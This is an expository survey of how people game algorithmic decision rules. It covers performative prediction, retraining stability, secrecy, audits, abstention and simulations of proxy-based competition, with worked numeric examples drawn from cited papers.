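Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in their survey *Performative Prediction*, trace economists' worry about this kind of loop to Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that publishing an economic forecast changes the economy and so makes the forecast wrong. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that a forecaster can take the forecast's effect into account. Simon's argument can be drawn on a square chart, with the forecast along the bottom and the outcome it causes up the side. Any unbroken line from the left edge to the right must meet the diagonal, where the forecast equals the outcome. The same argument shows that the small model always has a stable weight, because the retraining formula has no jumps.

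It doesn't show that retraining will find that weight. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) covers retraining for almost any kind of rule and response. In its framework, each rule θ produces its own data, D(θ), which includes people's features as well as their outcomes. A loss function gives the penalty for each wrong prediction. A rule is *stable* if no other rule has a lower average loss on the data that first rule produces. It is *optimal* if no other rule has a lower average loss when each rule is measured on the data it produces. In the small model with v = 2, the stable rule is 0.59 and the optimal one is 0.5.

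Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining settles on a single stable rule if

sensitivity × smoothness < curvature

*Sensitivity* is how far the data move when the rule changes by one unit, measured by the average distance that data points would have to travel to turn the old population into the new one. *Smoothness* is the most that the slope of the loss can change when a data point or the rule moves by one unit. Despite the name, it is larger for a less smooth loss, and a large value means that a small shift in the data can have a big effect on the retrained rule. *Curvature* is how sharply the loss rises as the rule moves away from the best one for the current data. A sharp rise limits how far retraining moves the rule. Each retraining multiplies the distance to the stable rule by at most sensitivity × smoothness/curvature. If that factor is one half, ten rounds cut the distance to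 at most about a thousandth of what it was.

Only the first of these three depends on people, and the designer can influence the other two through the loss she picks. The ridge penalty works partly by adding curvature to the loss.

For each condition, Perdomo and colleagues construct a case where retraining fails without it. If the loss has no curvature, for example, the rule can swing back and forth forever even if people hardly respond. But a particular system may settle without meeting every condition. In the small model, the theorem can't cover the full range of weights from 0 to 1 once v is above about 2.4, yet retraining settles for any v below 4.

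The same thing happened when Perdomo and colleagues simulated credit scoring with the records of 18,357 borrowers, who could alter three of their ten features, such as the number of open credit lines. Retraining settled within a few rounds when borrowers responded weakly but failed to settle when they responded strongly. A variant that changed the rule in small steps also settled under weak responses, although none of the settings met the stricter condition that the theory requires for this variant. All the simulated borrowers shifted their features by the same amount, so the simulation leaves out the differences in gaming ability that cause the harm in the small model.

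Their theory also bounds the distance between the stable and optimal rules. The distance is at most twice the sensitivity, multiplied by the most the loss can change when a data point moves by one unit, and divided by the curvature. So if people barely respond, a designer who retrains until the rule settles will end up close to the optimal rule.

### Rules with a cut-off

These results require that a small change in the rule has a small effect on the data. A pass mark can break this requirement, because moving it slightly can make a person near the line change her behaviour completely. In the pass-mark example, people need a quality of 60 to be qualified and will add as many as ten points to pass. Suppose the designer starts with a mark of 60 and changes it by whole points when retraining.

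Everyone with a quality between 50 and 60 now scores exactly 60. The designer sees a crowd of unqualified people at that score and raises the mark to 61, and a crowd forms at 61 instead. Each time she raises the mark, more of the crowd is qualified, because it includes more people with a quality above 60. At a mark of 65, half the crowd is qualified, and raising the mark further no longer looks worthwhile. Retraining stops there, with 5% of decisions wrong.

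A mark of 70 would make every decision correct. But from the data collected at a mark of 65, the designer would expect a mark of 70 to get 10% of decisions wrong, because it would turn away the qualified half of the crowd and everyone who honestly scores between 65 and 70. She can find out that 70 is better only by trying it or by modelling how people would respond. Every mark from 65 to 70 is stable, so a designer who started at 70 could stay there without any special commitment.

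Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a stable rule to an echo chamber, where nothing we hear challenges our beliefs. They point out that a designer can check from current data whether a rule is stable, but not whether it is optimal, because the data generally don't show how people would behave under a different rule.

In other cases with a cut-off, no single stable rule exists. For example, a traffic service might forecast the chance of a jam on one road. If the forecast is above one half, drivers avoid the road and there is no jam. If it is lower, they all take the road and cause a jam. A service that learns only from the previous day's traffic will alternate between forecasts of 0 and 1 and be wrong every day.

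Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, avoid this problem without assuming anything about how people respond. An online algorithm updates its rule after each round of data. It has *no regret* if, over many rounds, its average loss is barely higher than that of the best single rule for the same data. They prove that if a designer runs any such algorithm and then picks at random among all the rules it has used, the mixture is stable. For example, if the traffic service based its forecast on all past days, the forecast would hover around one half, and no fixed forecast would have done better on those days.

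The guarantee only compares the mixture with other rules on data that the mixture produced, so the designer in the pass-mark example could satisfy it at 65 and never discover 70. The mixture also picks rules at random, and Björkegren and colleagues remark that random rules in general undermine one of the main aims of transparency, which is that people know how an institution evaluates them.

### What retraining keeps

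Some designers have the opposite worry, that a rule will create the pattern it predicts. A video platform shows people the videos it expects them to watch longest, and the extra exposure increases the time they spend watching them. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, models the outcome as the current prediction multiplied by a feedback strength, plus a signal that doesn't depend on the rule, such as the video's quality.

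Suppose each minute of predicted watch time adds 1.5 minutes of real watching. Every retraining then multiplies the effect of the last prediction by 1.5, and the predictions grow without limit. Hardt adds a penalty on large predictions. With a penalty of 3, each retraining multiplies the effect by 1.5/4, or 0.375, so the influence of the starting rule soon fades. The predictions settle at 40% of the quality signal, which is too low, but they rank the videos correctly. However strong the feedback is, a large enough penalty will make the predictions settle and rank the videos correctly. Hardt also shows that two retrainings are enough to calculate the strength of the feedback, provided it doesn't change over time.

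The ranking is correct only if feedback is equally strong for every video. If two videos both have a quality signal of 10 minutes but feedback strengths of 0.5 and 1.5, the same penalty leads to predictions of 2.9 and 4.0 minutes. The platform would favour the second video because it responds more to promotion.

This result isn't reliable for gaming because Hardt assumes that, for people with given features, the average outcome changes linearly with the prediction. In the small model, a higher weight changes what the feature reveals about quality, and the relationship is nonlinear. Retraining in that model can alternate forever even though quality never changes.

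### Choosing what the designer wants

The results about optimal rules have so far assumed that the designer's objective is accuracy. Other objectives lead to other weights. Frankel and Kartik note that a designer who also cares about the resources people spend on gaming should choose a lower weight, and one whose rule encourages productive effort should choose a higher one. Suppose, in the small model with v = 2, that a share of every shift is real improvement and the designer wants to predict people's quality after they have responded. The best weight is 0.5 if none of the shift is real, 0.71 if half of it is, and 1 if all of it is. An employer hiring someone to get websites up the search rankings may even want to find the people with the most gaming ability, and should then give the feature more weight than retraining would.

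Accuracy can also be a bad objective in itself, because a designer can improve it by making people easier to predict. Perdomo and colleagues describe a bank that charges higher interest to borrowers it considers risky, which makes them more likely to default. The table applies a formula from their paper to invented numbers. If the bank forecast a 50% chance of default for everybody, 70% of a riskier group and 30% of a safer group would default. For each percentage point the bank raises its forecast for a group above 50%, that group's default rate rises by a fifth of a point, and for each point it lowers the forecast below 50%, the rate falls by the same amount.

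| Rule | Forecast for the riskier group | Defaults in that group | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the effect of forecasts | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| Stable | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| Optimal | 83% | 77% | 0.183 |

The stable forecast comes true exactly. The optimal one is exaggerated but has the smallest error, because it pushes the riskier group towards certain default and the safer group towards certain repayment. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this *steering*, as opposed to learning. The best rule here reacts more strongly than the stable one, whereas in the gaming model it reacts less. A modeller therefore needs to know the direction of the feedback before advising a designer to react less. The modeller should also ask whether the bank should optimise accuracy at all, since the riskier borrowers default more often under the optimal rule than under either of the other rules.

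In *Classification in Equilibrium*, Penn and Patty (2025) model people who choose whether to comply with a standard and a designer who commits to a rule for rewarding them based on a noisy score. They prove that the best rule always uses a single cut-off, but it may reward people *below* the cut-off, even if the designer only wants to classify as many people correctly as possible.

An invented example shows how this can happen. An online marketplace awards a badge meant to identify honest sellers. Of 100 sellers, 70 would not find honesty worthwhile under any rule. The other 30 value being honest a tenth as much as they value the badge. The marketplace sees only a rough score for each seller.

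| | Low score | Middle score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest sellers | 5% | 35% | 60% |
| Dishonest sellers | 20% | 50% | 30% |

The marketplace classifies 67 sellers correctly on average if it gives badges to high scorers, and 70 if it gives no badges. If it gives badges to *low* scorers, honesty reduces a seller's chance of a badge from 20% to 5%. The expected loss, 15% of the badge's value, is more than honesty is worth to an honest seller, so all 30 become dishonest. The marketplace then wrongly gives badges to 20 sellers and correctly refuses 80. This is its highest accuracy, but there are no honest sellers left for it to identify.

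An accuracy objective doesn't always lead to this. It does in the example only because the score is poor and the honest sellers are easy to discourage. Penn and Patty warn that a designer who applies the same objective to two populations may encourage compliance in one and discourage it in the other, and so create a difference between them.

They also give conditions on the designer's objective that rule out rewarding low scorers. A marketplace would never choose a rule that rewards low scorers if it wanted as many honest sellers as possible, or if it required a minimum share of badges to go to honest sellers, since that rule gives them none. When people can also cheat, by paying to look more compliant than they are, the best rule may reward only a middle band of scores, or only the scores outside it. A modeller who allows only rules that reward higher scores would miss these possibilities,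 including harmful rules that a designer might find by optimising accuracy.

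## Including secrecy, audits and penalties

In the models so far, people know the rule exactly, and nobody checks whether their features are genuine. A real lender may keep its formula secret, or audit some applications and penalize the people it catches gaming. Secrecy, audits and penalties all change what a person expects to gain from gaming, so a model of her best response should include them.

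### What people believe about the rule

In the pass-mark example, people with a quality of 60 or more are qualified, passing is worth 10 and each added point costs 1. Suppose the designer keeps the mark secret, and people think it is equally likely to be 60 or 70. Reaching 60 brings only an even chance of passing, which is worth 5, so only people between 55 and 60 go up to 60. People between 65 and 70 go up to 70 to be sure of passing, and everyone else stays where they are.

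| Real mark | Errors if the mark is public | Errors if people expect 60 or 70 |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 10% wrongly accepted | 5% wrongly accepted |
| 61 | 9% wrongly accepted | 1% wrongly rejected |
| 70 | None | 5% wrongly rejected |

Secrecy helps when the cutoff is 60 but hurts when it is 70. It works best with a cutoff of 61, because everyone who gamed her way to 60 just misses. That only works while applicants mistakenly believe 60 is enough, and once they find out it isn't, they will aim for 61.

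The designer could instead announce that she will toss a coin to choose between 60 and 70. People then behave exactly as in the last column, but their belief is correct, so they have nothing to learn. She gets 5% of decisions wrong whichever way the coin lands. A model of a random rule therefore needs only the odds, while a model of a secret rule also needs people's beliefs and an account of how they learn.

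People may also have no idea how likely each possible rule is. In *Ambiguous Strategic Classification*, Hikri and Rosenfeld (2026) let the designer publish a list or range of possible rules that includes the real one. People plan for the worst case, so they change their features only if they can satisfy every rule on the list. If the designer says the mark is somewhere from 60 to 70 and then uses 60, nobody below 60 tries to raise their score, and every decision is correct. But qualified people between 60 and 70 spend an average of 5 on points they didn't need.

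The main example is a firm that announces its coding interview will test either problem-solving or algorithmic fundamentals, without saying which. A candidate who is weak in one of them has to prepare for both, and may find that this takes too much effort. In this way, a list of simple rules can sort people by a more complicated standard than any single rule on the list. In some cases the result is more accurate than the best single rule would be even if nobody changed their behavior in response to it.

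Too much ambiguity can hurt even the designer, because it can also discourage qualified people. A designer with complete freedom could list her rule alongside its exact opposite, and nobody could be sure of passing. Hikri and Rosenfeld therefore add a regulator who limits the list. Their experiments use simulated behaviour, and the results depend on people wanting a guaranteed pass, because someone willing to risk failing would prepare for only one of the listed rules.

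### When uncertainty spreads effort

In 1830 the philosopher Jeremy Bentham argued that candidates for the civil service would study the whole syllabus if they couldn't tell which part the exam would cover. Designers of AI benchmarks hide test questions for a similar reason. In *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018) work out when such secrecy succeeds and what its drawbacks are.

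Suppose a health ministry pays hospital managers for shorter waiting times and for safety. Each manager finds one of these tasks easier, and only she knows which. If e is her effort on the easier task and h her effort on the harder one, her cost of effort is (e + λh)²/2, where λ is at least 1. The ministry wants balance, so it counts the smaller effort δ times as heavily as the larger.

Under a published formula that pays the same for both tasks, she works only on the easier one. The ministry would have to pay exactly λ times as much for the harder task to get her to do both. Offering two formulas and letting managers choose doesn't solve this. A formula that pays extra for safety, to help managers who find safety hard, is even more attractive to those who find it easy. Ederer and colleagues prove that no menu of published linear formulas gets both kinds of manager to work on both tasks.

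The ministry can toss a coin instead. One task earns β per unit and the other earns kβ, and the manager doesn't know which is which until she has done the work. If she dislikes risk, she can protect herself by doing similar amounts of both. When she works on both tasks, her efforts satisfy

e + λh = β(1 + k)/(1 + λ)

e − h = ln[(λ − k)/(1 − kλ)] / [rβ(1 − k)]

where r is her dislike of risk. The second equation gives the gap between her efforts, which shrinks as she becomes more averse to risk or as the two possible formulas become more different. The table takes λ = 1.2, β = 1 and k = 0, so only the task that wins the toss earns anything.

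| Dislike of risk, r | Effort on the easier task | Effort on the harder task |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.45 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.23 | 0.19 |

The ministry has to compensate her for the risk, or she won't take the job. Some of the risk comes from the toss, and the rest comes from luck in the measures. That luck matters more when pay depends mainly on one measure, because good luck on one task can no longer offset bad luck on the other. The next table applies the paper's formulas with λ = 1.2 and δ = 3, and shows what the ministry has left after paying her. The measures are less noisy in the second column, by just enough to make the published schemes equally good in both.

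| Scheme | r = 1 | r = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Best published linear formulas | 0.045 | 0.045 |
| Best coin toss | 0.037 | 0.061 |
| If the ministry knew which task was easier | 0.086 | 0.086 |

Ederer and colleagues prove that a published scheme is better if the designer knows which task each person finds easier, if people aren't risk-averse enough to work on both tasks, or if δ is no larger than λ. The coin toss is better if the designer cares enough about balance and one of three other conditions holds: people only slightly prefer one task, they strongly dislike risk and the measures are precise, or luck affects both measures almost equally.

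The toss doesn't require much commitment. The ministry can pick the formula while managers are working, which gives the same result, or after seeing their performance, which works at least as well. But the comparison covers only linear published formulas. In principle, a more complicated published formula could always replace the toss and cost the ministry less, though managers might not understand it.

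The ministry in this model pays for the risk it creates, but an aid agency that hides its rule does not. A model of such an agency should therefore count the burden of uncertainty on applicants as well as the burden of gaming.

### Hiding a rule that changes

A university may hide this year's admission rule even though applicants know last year's. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) studies a designer who judges applicants one at a time and changes her rule as she learns from mistakes. Applicants can't see the current rule, so they respond to a weighted average of past rules, with each rule weighted γ times as much as the one after it.

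One reason secrecy can multiply the designer's mistakes is that applicants keep responding to rules she has dropped. With γ = 0.9, a new rule needs seven rounds before it outweighs a long-standing old one. Even if the new rule is right, qualified applicants may be rejected because they keep making the change that used to work. In the worst case, this multiplies mistakes by about 1/(1 − γ), or ten.

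The other reason is that a rejected applicant reveals less when the rule is secret, because she may have changed her features in vain. When the rule is public, an applicant who can't pass has no reason to change anything, so the designer sees her real features and can learn from the error. Secrecy can multiply the number of mistakes by as much as the number of different starting points from which people can reach the same set of features.

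These are worst-case results for an unlucky sequence of applicants. They assume that a perfect rule exists, that the designer's learning method involves no randomness, and that applicants base their behaviour on the past without guessing how the rule will change. Even then, a cautious method never makes many more mistakes than there are candidate rules. So the paper shows that secrecy can backfire badly, but not that it usually does. Its applicants hold outdated beliefs, whereas the hospital managers know the odds. A modeller should find out which is closer to the case being modelled.

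### The legal arguments about disclosure

Secrecy also has effects that accuracy doesn't measure. *The Algorithm Game* (Bambauer and Zarsky, 2018) lists four values at stake: accuracy, efficiency, the autonomy of the people being assessed, and a fair distribution of gains and losses. Gaming serves autonomy because it gives people some control over how an institution judges them. The designer's countermeasures can reduce that control and, like gaming, can hurt some groups more than others.

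In employment, credit and insurance, American law often makes gaming easier by requiring openness and restricting what information a designer may collect or use. In tax and criminal investigation, it often makes gaming harder by compelling people to disclose the truth. Bambauer and Zarsky don't rank the four values, and they think public debate suffers because the law's priorities are hidden.

Alternatives to secrecy include collecting more data and relying on features that people can't easily change. An institution can also stop sorting people and use a queue or a lottery. The United States uses a lottery when it draws visa winners within each eligible country. A lottery is a useful baseline for a model because it has no score to game. If a secret rule does no better than a lottery once people respond to it, there is little reason to use it.

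Cofone and Strandburg (2019), in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, argue that officials and companies cite gaming far too readily to justify secrecy. For example, the police in Baltimore County refused to disclose even the legal requirements for using a phone-tracking device, saying this might reveal how they used it. Before accepting such an argument, Cofone and Strandburg would ask how closely the features an algorithm uses are tied to what its designer wants to know, how easily people can change those features, and whether the changes lead to wrong decisions.

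The models in earlier sections can help answer all three questions. The case for keeping an age limit secret fails the second test, because people can't change their age. The case for hiding that a course in managing money counts towards a loan may fail the third, if people who take the course become better borrowers. The case for secrecy also fails the third test when applicants would use what they learn to correct an error in the score.

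Disclosure can be partial. A designer could publish the list of features but not their weights, or the weights but not the pass mark, and a modeller can calculate the effect of each separately. Cofone and Strandburg believe that designers can usually reveal a good deal without causing harmful gaming, but they argue from the structure of such systems and don't measure how often this is true. Björkegren and colleagues did measure the loss from transparency for one phone-based system in Kenya.

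A designer may also prefer secrecy out of self-interest. Secrecy can cost less than building a rule that is hard to game, and it can be a source of income. *From threat to opportunity* (Sax and Wang, 2025) describes companies that sell guidance on their own scores. The American credit-scoring company FICO sells consumers information about how its score works and what affects theirs. The dating app Tinder announced a coaching service to help users get more matches, but later abandoned it.

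In the pass-mark example, suppose that adding a point costs everybody 2, so people add at most five points and a mark of 65 makes every decision correct. The designer then sells guidance that halves this cost, for a negligible fee, and half of the applicants buy it. Buyers whose quality is between 55 and 60 can now pass, so 2.5% of decisions are wrong, all in favour of buyers.

Sax and Wang worry about this unfairness and the resulting incentive to keep a system confusing so that people will pay for help. Two services, one of which never launched, are too few to show how common the practice is. The European Union's Digital Services Act limits the practice somewhat by requiring online platforms to state the main parameters of their recommendation systems in plain language.

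### Audits and penalties

Suppose passing is worth 10 and gaming costs 2. If the designer catches a person, that person loses the benefit and pays a penalty of 10. With a chance p of detection, her expected gain is

10(1 − p) − 10p − 2 = 8 − 20p

Gaming is therefore worthwhile only if p is below 0.4. In general, the limit is (V − c)/(V + F), where V is the value of passing, c the cost of gaming and F the penalty. With no penalty beyond losing the benefit, the limit is 0.8, and with a penalty of 30 it is 0.2. This assumes that people care only about their average gain. If they dislike risk, a lower chance of detection will deter them.

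In the pass-mark example the cost depends on how many points a person needs, so audits stop the people furthest from the mark first.

| Chance of detection | Most points worth adding | Wrongly accepted at a mark of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10% |
| 0.2 | 6 | 4.8% |
| 0.4 | 2 | 1.2% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0% |

Most of the improvement comes from deterrence. At 0.2, four people in a hundred no longer try, and audits catch only about one more. Counting only the people caught would badly underestimate the audits' effect.

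Audits can also do harm if the designer has already allowed for gaming in another way. Without audits, a mark of 70 makes every decision correct. Suppose she adds audits that detect gaming with probability 0.2 but keeps the mark at 70. Qualified people between 60 and 64 no longer find gaming worthwhile, and she catches a fifth of those between 64 and 70, who still game. The error rises from zero to 5.2%, all of it from rejecting qualified people. To avoid these errors, she has to lower the mark when she introduces audits.

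These figures also assume that the designer never accuses an honest person. With 1,000 applicants, a mark of 60 and a detection chance of 0.2, 60 people game and the designer catches 12. If she wrongly accuses 3% of the 400 people who pass honestly, she accuses another 12, so half of the accused are innocent. A larger penalty allows her to audit less, but it does more harm to each innocent person she accuses.

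People are deterred by how likely they think they are to be caught, so a designer may want to publicise her audit rate even if she keeps the method secret. She also needs to commit to continuing the audits. At a rate of 0.5, nobody games and the audits find nothing, so judging by the latest data, she could save money by stopping. If people realise she has stopped, they will start gaming again.

### When some manipulation is useful

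Deterring all manipulation isn't always the best aim. In *Can Author Manipulation of AI Referees be Welfare Improving?*, Gans (2025) models academic peer review in which referees can have an AI system write their reviews, and authors can manipulate the AI to get a more favorable review. If AI reviews are cheap, referees may stop reading papers. If the reviews are also poor, peer review can collapse because nobody is separating good papers from bad.

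Moderate detection can help here because only authors with weak papers then manipulate. The audit calculation shows how this can happen, though its numbers are not from Gans's model. Suppose acceptance is worth 10, and an honest author has a 60% chance of it with a strong paper and a 30% chance with a weak one. Honesty is then worth 6 with a strong paper and 3 with a weak one. Manipulation ensures acceptance unless detected, with the same costs and penalty as before, so it is worth 8 − 20p to either author.

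| Chance of detection | Who manipulates | What a detected manipulation reveals about the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | Everyone | Nothing |
| 0.1 to 0.25 | Only authors of weak papers | It is weak |
| Above 0.25 | Nobody | There is none to detect |

In the middle range of Gans's model, catching an author also identifies a weak paper. Referees therefore review some papers themselves and leave others to the AI, which may be enough to keep the system going. Gaming was similarly informative in the simulation by Björkegren and colleagues, where it revealed who people were.

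Gans finds this benefit only when AI reviews are cheap and poor. When their quality is moderate or high, strong detection is best, because referees can then safely leave all reviewing to the AI. The result is theoretical, and a journal would need to know roughly how good its AI reviews are before using it to justify tolerating any manipulation.

### Declining to decide

A designer can also have the algorithm send doubtful cases to a person instead of deciding them, which computer scientists call *abstention*. In *When In Doubt, Abstain*, Alkarmi, Huang and Liu (2025) add this option to a game in which the designer moves first and people can change how they appear to the algorithm but not their underlying qualities. They prove that having the option never leaves the designer worse off if she uses it optimally, since she can always choose not to use it.

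In their example, true scores are spread evenly from −2 to 2, everyone above zero is qualified, and the algorithm's cut-off is fixed at zero. Suppose people can raise their scores by up to 1. Without abstention, everyone between −1 and 0 passes the cut-off by gaming, and a quarter of all decisions are wrong.

Now suppose the designer abstains on scores between −1 and 1. A person needs a score of 1 for a definite yes, and unqualified people can't reach that score. Those between −1 and 0 keep their scores and go to review. If a review adds a fifth as much to the loss as a wrong decision does, the designer's average loss falls from 0.25 to 0.05. If a review adds more than half as much, she does better to abstain only between −0.5 and 0.5. Everyone in that range then games her score to get out of it, so no reviews take place, but the average loss still falls to 0.125 because fewer unqualified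 people can reach the new target.

In this example, abstention deters gaming by raising the score that people need, but it looks more valuable than it is because the cut-off is fixed. If the designer could move the cut-off to 1, she would make no errors and need no reviews. Abstention is more useful to a designer who has to use an algorithm she can't adjust. In the example, abstention achieves nothing if gaming is so easy that anyone can reach any score.

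Like a higher pass mark, abstention burdens qualified people, because those who score between 0 and 1 have to game to get a definite yes. The burden is larger in the model because it assumes that people who go to review gain nothing from it. If reviewers accepted qualified people quickly and reliably, many qualified people could leave their scores alone, but unqualified people might also find it worthwhile to seek review. A modeller should therefore include the reviewer's decision and the delay in each applicant's expected gain.

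## Simulating many actors at once

In most of the models so far, one person's success doesn't take a place from anyone else. In the pass-mark example, everyone who reaches the mark passes. Suppose instead that only the top 40% of scores pass. People near the mark add points to get in, which raises the mark, so others need more points too. The mark stops rising at 70, because anyone with a quality below 60 would have to add more than ten points to reach it. Competition alone produces the same mark that a designer with foresight would have chosen.

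A modeller can solve a model on paper when everyone has the same costs and sees the same cutoff at the same moment. The equations become much harder to solve when several kinds of actor compete, act on old information and affect one another through several channels. In a credit market, for example, borrowers respond to a score that rival lenders share, other firms sell advice on raising it, and a regulator steps in after a scandal. In a simulation, the modeller instead writes down how each part of the system behaves, and a computer applies those rules step by step. Unlike a theorem, which covers every case that meets its conditions, a simulation covers only the settings that somebody has run.

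### Four kinds of simulation

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| System dynamics | Totals, the flows that change them, and delays | The path of each total over time | Ignores differences between individuals |
| Agent-based model | Each actor's traits, information and rule of behaviour | What happens to each actor and to the whole, over many runs | The actors may have good reason to abandon their rules |
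| Evolutionary model | Competing practices, how well each does, and how practices spread | The share of each practice over time | Usually leaves out foresight |
| Empirical game-theoretic analysis | A simulator and a list of strategies | Estimated payoffs, and the combinations that nobody gains by leaving | Covers only the strategies on the list |

The last method addresses a weakness of agent-based models. Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald (2024), in *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, argue that agent-based modelling alone is too flexible, because an analyst can find rules that produce almost any outcome. They care most about the outcomes that would follow if the actors chose sensibly. The analyst therefore runs the simulator many times with different combinations of strategies, averages what each actor earns, and treats the averages as the payoffs of a game.

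Suppose a simulation of two schools competing for pupils gives these average payoffs to a school, depending on what it and its rival do.

| | Rival teaches broadly | Rival drills for the test |
|---|---|---|
| Teach broadly | 5 | 2 |
| Drill for the test | 7 | 3 |

If both schools teach broadly, either can gain 2 by switching to drilling. If both drill, neither gains by switching alone, so both drilling is a *Nash equilibrium*. Both would be better off if both taught broadly, but a simulation of two schools that teach broadly and have no reason to switch would not reveal the problem.

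The answer depends on which strategies the analyst includes. Suppose the analyst adds a third, in which a school teaches broadly and publishes its pupils' work. This strategy earns 4 against a school that drills, so drilling at both schools is no longer an equilibrium. If a school earns 4.5 when both publish, but only 4 if it alone switches to another strategy, publishing at both schools is an equilibrium. Wellman and colleagues describe ways to search for such strategies automatically. They also warn that the payoffs come from noisy runs and that the simulator is only an approximation. In the table, drilling beats broad teaching by only 1 when the rival drills, so an error of that size could change the conclusion.

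In a 2003 tournament, software traders managed a simulated supply chain. The method helped analysts explain why the tournament was prone to bouts of ruinous price cutting.

### Late information in a bike-sharing scheme

System dynamics is most useful when delays matter more than differences between people. Suppose a bike station has had 4 bikes for several hours and its operator wants 10. Each hour, the operator offers rewards that bring in half the bikes it thinks are missing or remove half the bikes it thinks are surplus.

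| Hour | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bikes, with a current count | 4 | 7 | 8.5 | 9.3 | 9.6 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 10 | 10 |
| Bikes, with a two-hour-old count | 4 | 7 | 10 | 13 | 14.5 | 14.5 | 13 | 10.8 | 8.5 |

With the old count, the operator keeps paying for extra bikes after the station has enough. The rule and the users' response are the same in both rows.

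New York's Citi Bike scheme gives points to users who take bikes from crowded stations or return them to stations that are short of bikes. Sankaran, Palomino and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a System Dynamics Framework for Human-ML Decisions*, examined one busy station in August 2023 and found more badly timed rewards than well timed ones. In the model they then built of the scheme, the rewards are misaligned because the operator offers them at the wrong times, and no user games the scheme by creating a shortage to earn points.

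In the model, the number of bikes at a station rises with returns and falls with rentals. Two feedback loops run through the users, who avoid returning bikes to a nearly full station and avoid looking for bikes at a nearly empty one. Two more run through the operator, which rewards returns when it fears running out of bikes and rewards rentals when it fears running out of docks. The operator's estimate of how full a station is moves towards

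w × actual level + (1 − w) × forecast level

where w is the weight on live data. If the station is 10% full, the forecast was 60% and w is 0.2, the estimate heads for 50%, and the operator sees no cause for alarm. With w at 0.8 it heads for 20%. The operator's sense of risk then follows this estimate after a further delay.

To improve their forecasts, the researchers replaced a standard statistical method with a neural network. At one station, the network's squared error was about 28% lower for rentals and 19% lower for returns. But when they used its forecasts to plan deliveries and removals of bikes over four days, the number of times a user found no bike or no dock rose from 37 to 72. The network had consistently predicted too few returns, so the planned deliveries filled the docks.

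Squared error hides this kind of mistake. A forecast that is one bike too low in each of ten periods has an average squared error of only 1, but ends up ten bikes too low in total. A forecast that alternates between two bikes too high and two too low has an average squared error of 4, but its mistakes cancel. After the researchers corrected the network's bias, its forecasts led to 22% fewer failures than the statistical forecast.

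They also ran 432 simulations of two neighbouring stations that began the day empty, varying the operator's delays, planning horizon and target range.

| Delay in the operator's sense of risk | Runs in which rewards beat offering none |
|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 89 of 144 |
| 60 minutes | 81 of 144 |
| 120 minutes | 19 of 144 |

Shorter delays weren't always better. With a narrower target range, an hour's delay did slightly better than half an hour. With the longer delay, the operator kept sending bikes to one station longer, so the other ran low sooner and its own rewards began in time for the later shortage. This was partly luck, and it shows why Sankaran and colleagues recommend policies that work tolerably across many settings over the one with the best simulated result. They had only one month of reward data and could use only two stations, so their figures aren't estimates for the whole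 scheme.

### When rivals set the standard

System dynamics can't show which individuals succeed, and in a contest that can be what keeps gaming going. Braganza (2018), in *Proxyeconomics, the inevitable corruption of proxy-based competition*, models people who compete on a measure such as publications, profits or test scores. As in the multitask model, the measure and the goal are two arrows with an angle A between them. Each actor has a practice, meaning a usual way of working, which is an arrow at an angle φ from the measure. With effort e,

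measure = e × cos φ

goal = e × cos(A − φ)

A practice at φ = 0 serves only the measure, and one at φ = A serves only the goal. Effort e has a cost of e²/t, where t is the actor's talent. The table compares two research labs of equal talent (t = 10) when A is 45°.

| Lab | Practice angle | Effort | Measure | Goal | Cost of effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measure-oriented | 5° | 10 | 10.0 | 7.7 | 10.0 |
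| Goal-oriented | 40° | 10 | 7.7 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Goal-oriented, matching the first lab's measure | 40° | 13 | 10.0 | 13.0 | 16.9 |

The goal-oriented lab can keep up only by bearing a 69% higher cost. If it does, it contributes far more to the goal than its rival, but the measure doesn't show the difference.

The simulation typically follows 100 actors. Each round has four steps:

1. In random order, actors adjust their effort to suit themselves. They care about their contribution to the goal, the cost of effort, and how far they are above or below a survival threshold on the measure. A shortfall hurts 2.25 times as much as an equal surplus pleases.
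2. The computer ranks everyone on the measure. If competition is set at 0.9, only the top 10% are above the threshold.
3. Each actor below the threshold has a chance, typically one in ten, of leaving the system for good.
4. A newcomer takes each empty place and copies the practice of a randomly chosen winner, with a small random change.

In the main version, actors choose their effort but not their practice. Practices still move towards the measure, because actors whose practices favour it are more likely to survive and be copied. Braganza offers this to explain why people in such systems often say competition stops them from doing their job properly, yet nothing changes. An actor who reforms alone is more likely to drop out, and the newcomer who replaces her copies a winner.

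Stronger competition speeds up this shift. It also raises effort at first, but when the threshold is very high, some actors decide they can't reach it and stop trying. At a competition level of 0.9, the actors who stop tend to be the goal-oriented ones, including some of the most talented. Some losers contribute more to the goal than many winners do.

In a later version, *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* (2022), Braganza concludes that people's own wish to serve the goal can stop the shift before everyone serves only the measure. This seems to follow from the formulas, in which actors with a goal-oriented practice get more satisfaction from each unit of effort, so they work harder, and this raises their measure too.

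The model reproduces some patterns from laboratory contests. For example, effort peaks at a moderate level of competition, and some contestants give up. These matches support the model's account of effort, but they don't test the claim that practices drift towards the measure over many rounds. The model also has no designer who notices the drift and changes the measure.

### A decline that nobody intends

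*The natural selection of bad science* (Smaldino and McElreath, 2016) simulates labs that compete for publications. More productive labs are more likely to pass on their research methods. Over time, research quality falls and false findings increase, even though no lab sets out to mislead anyone.

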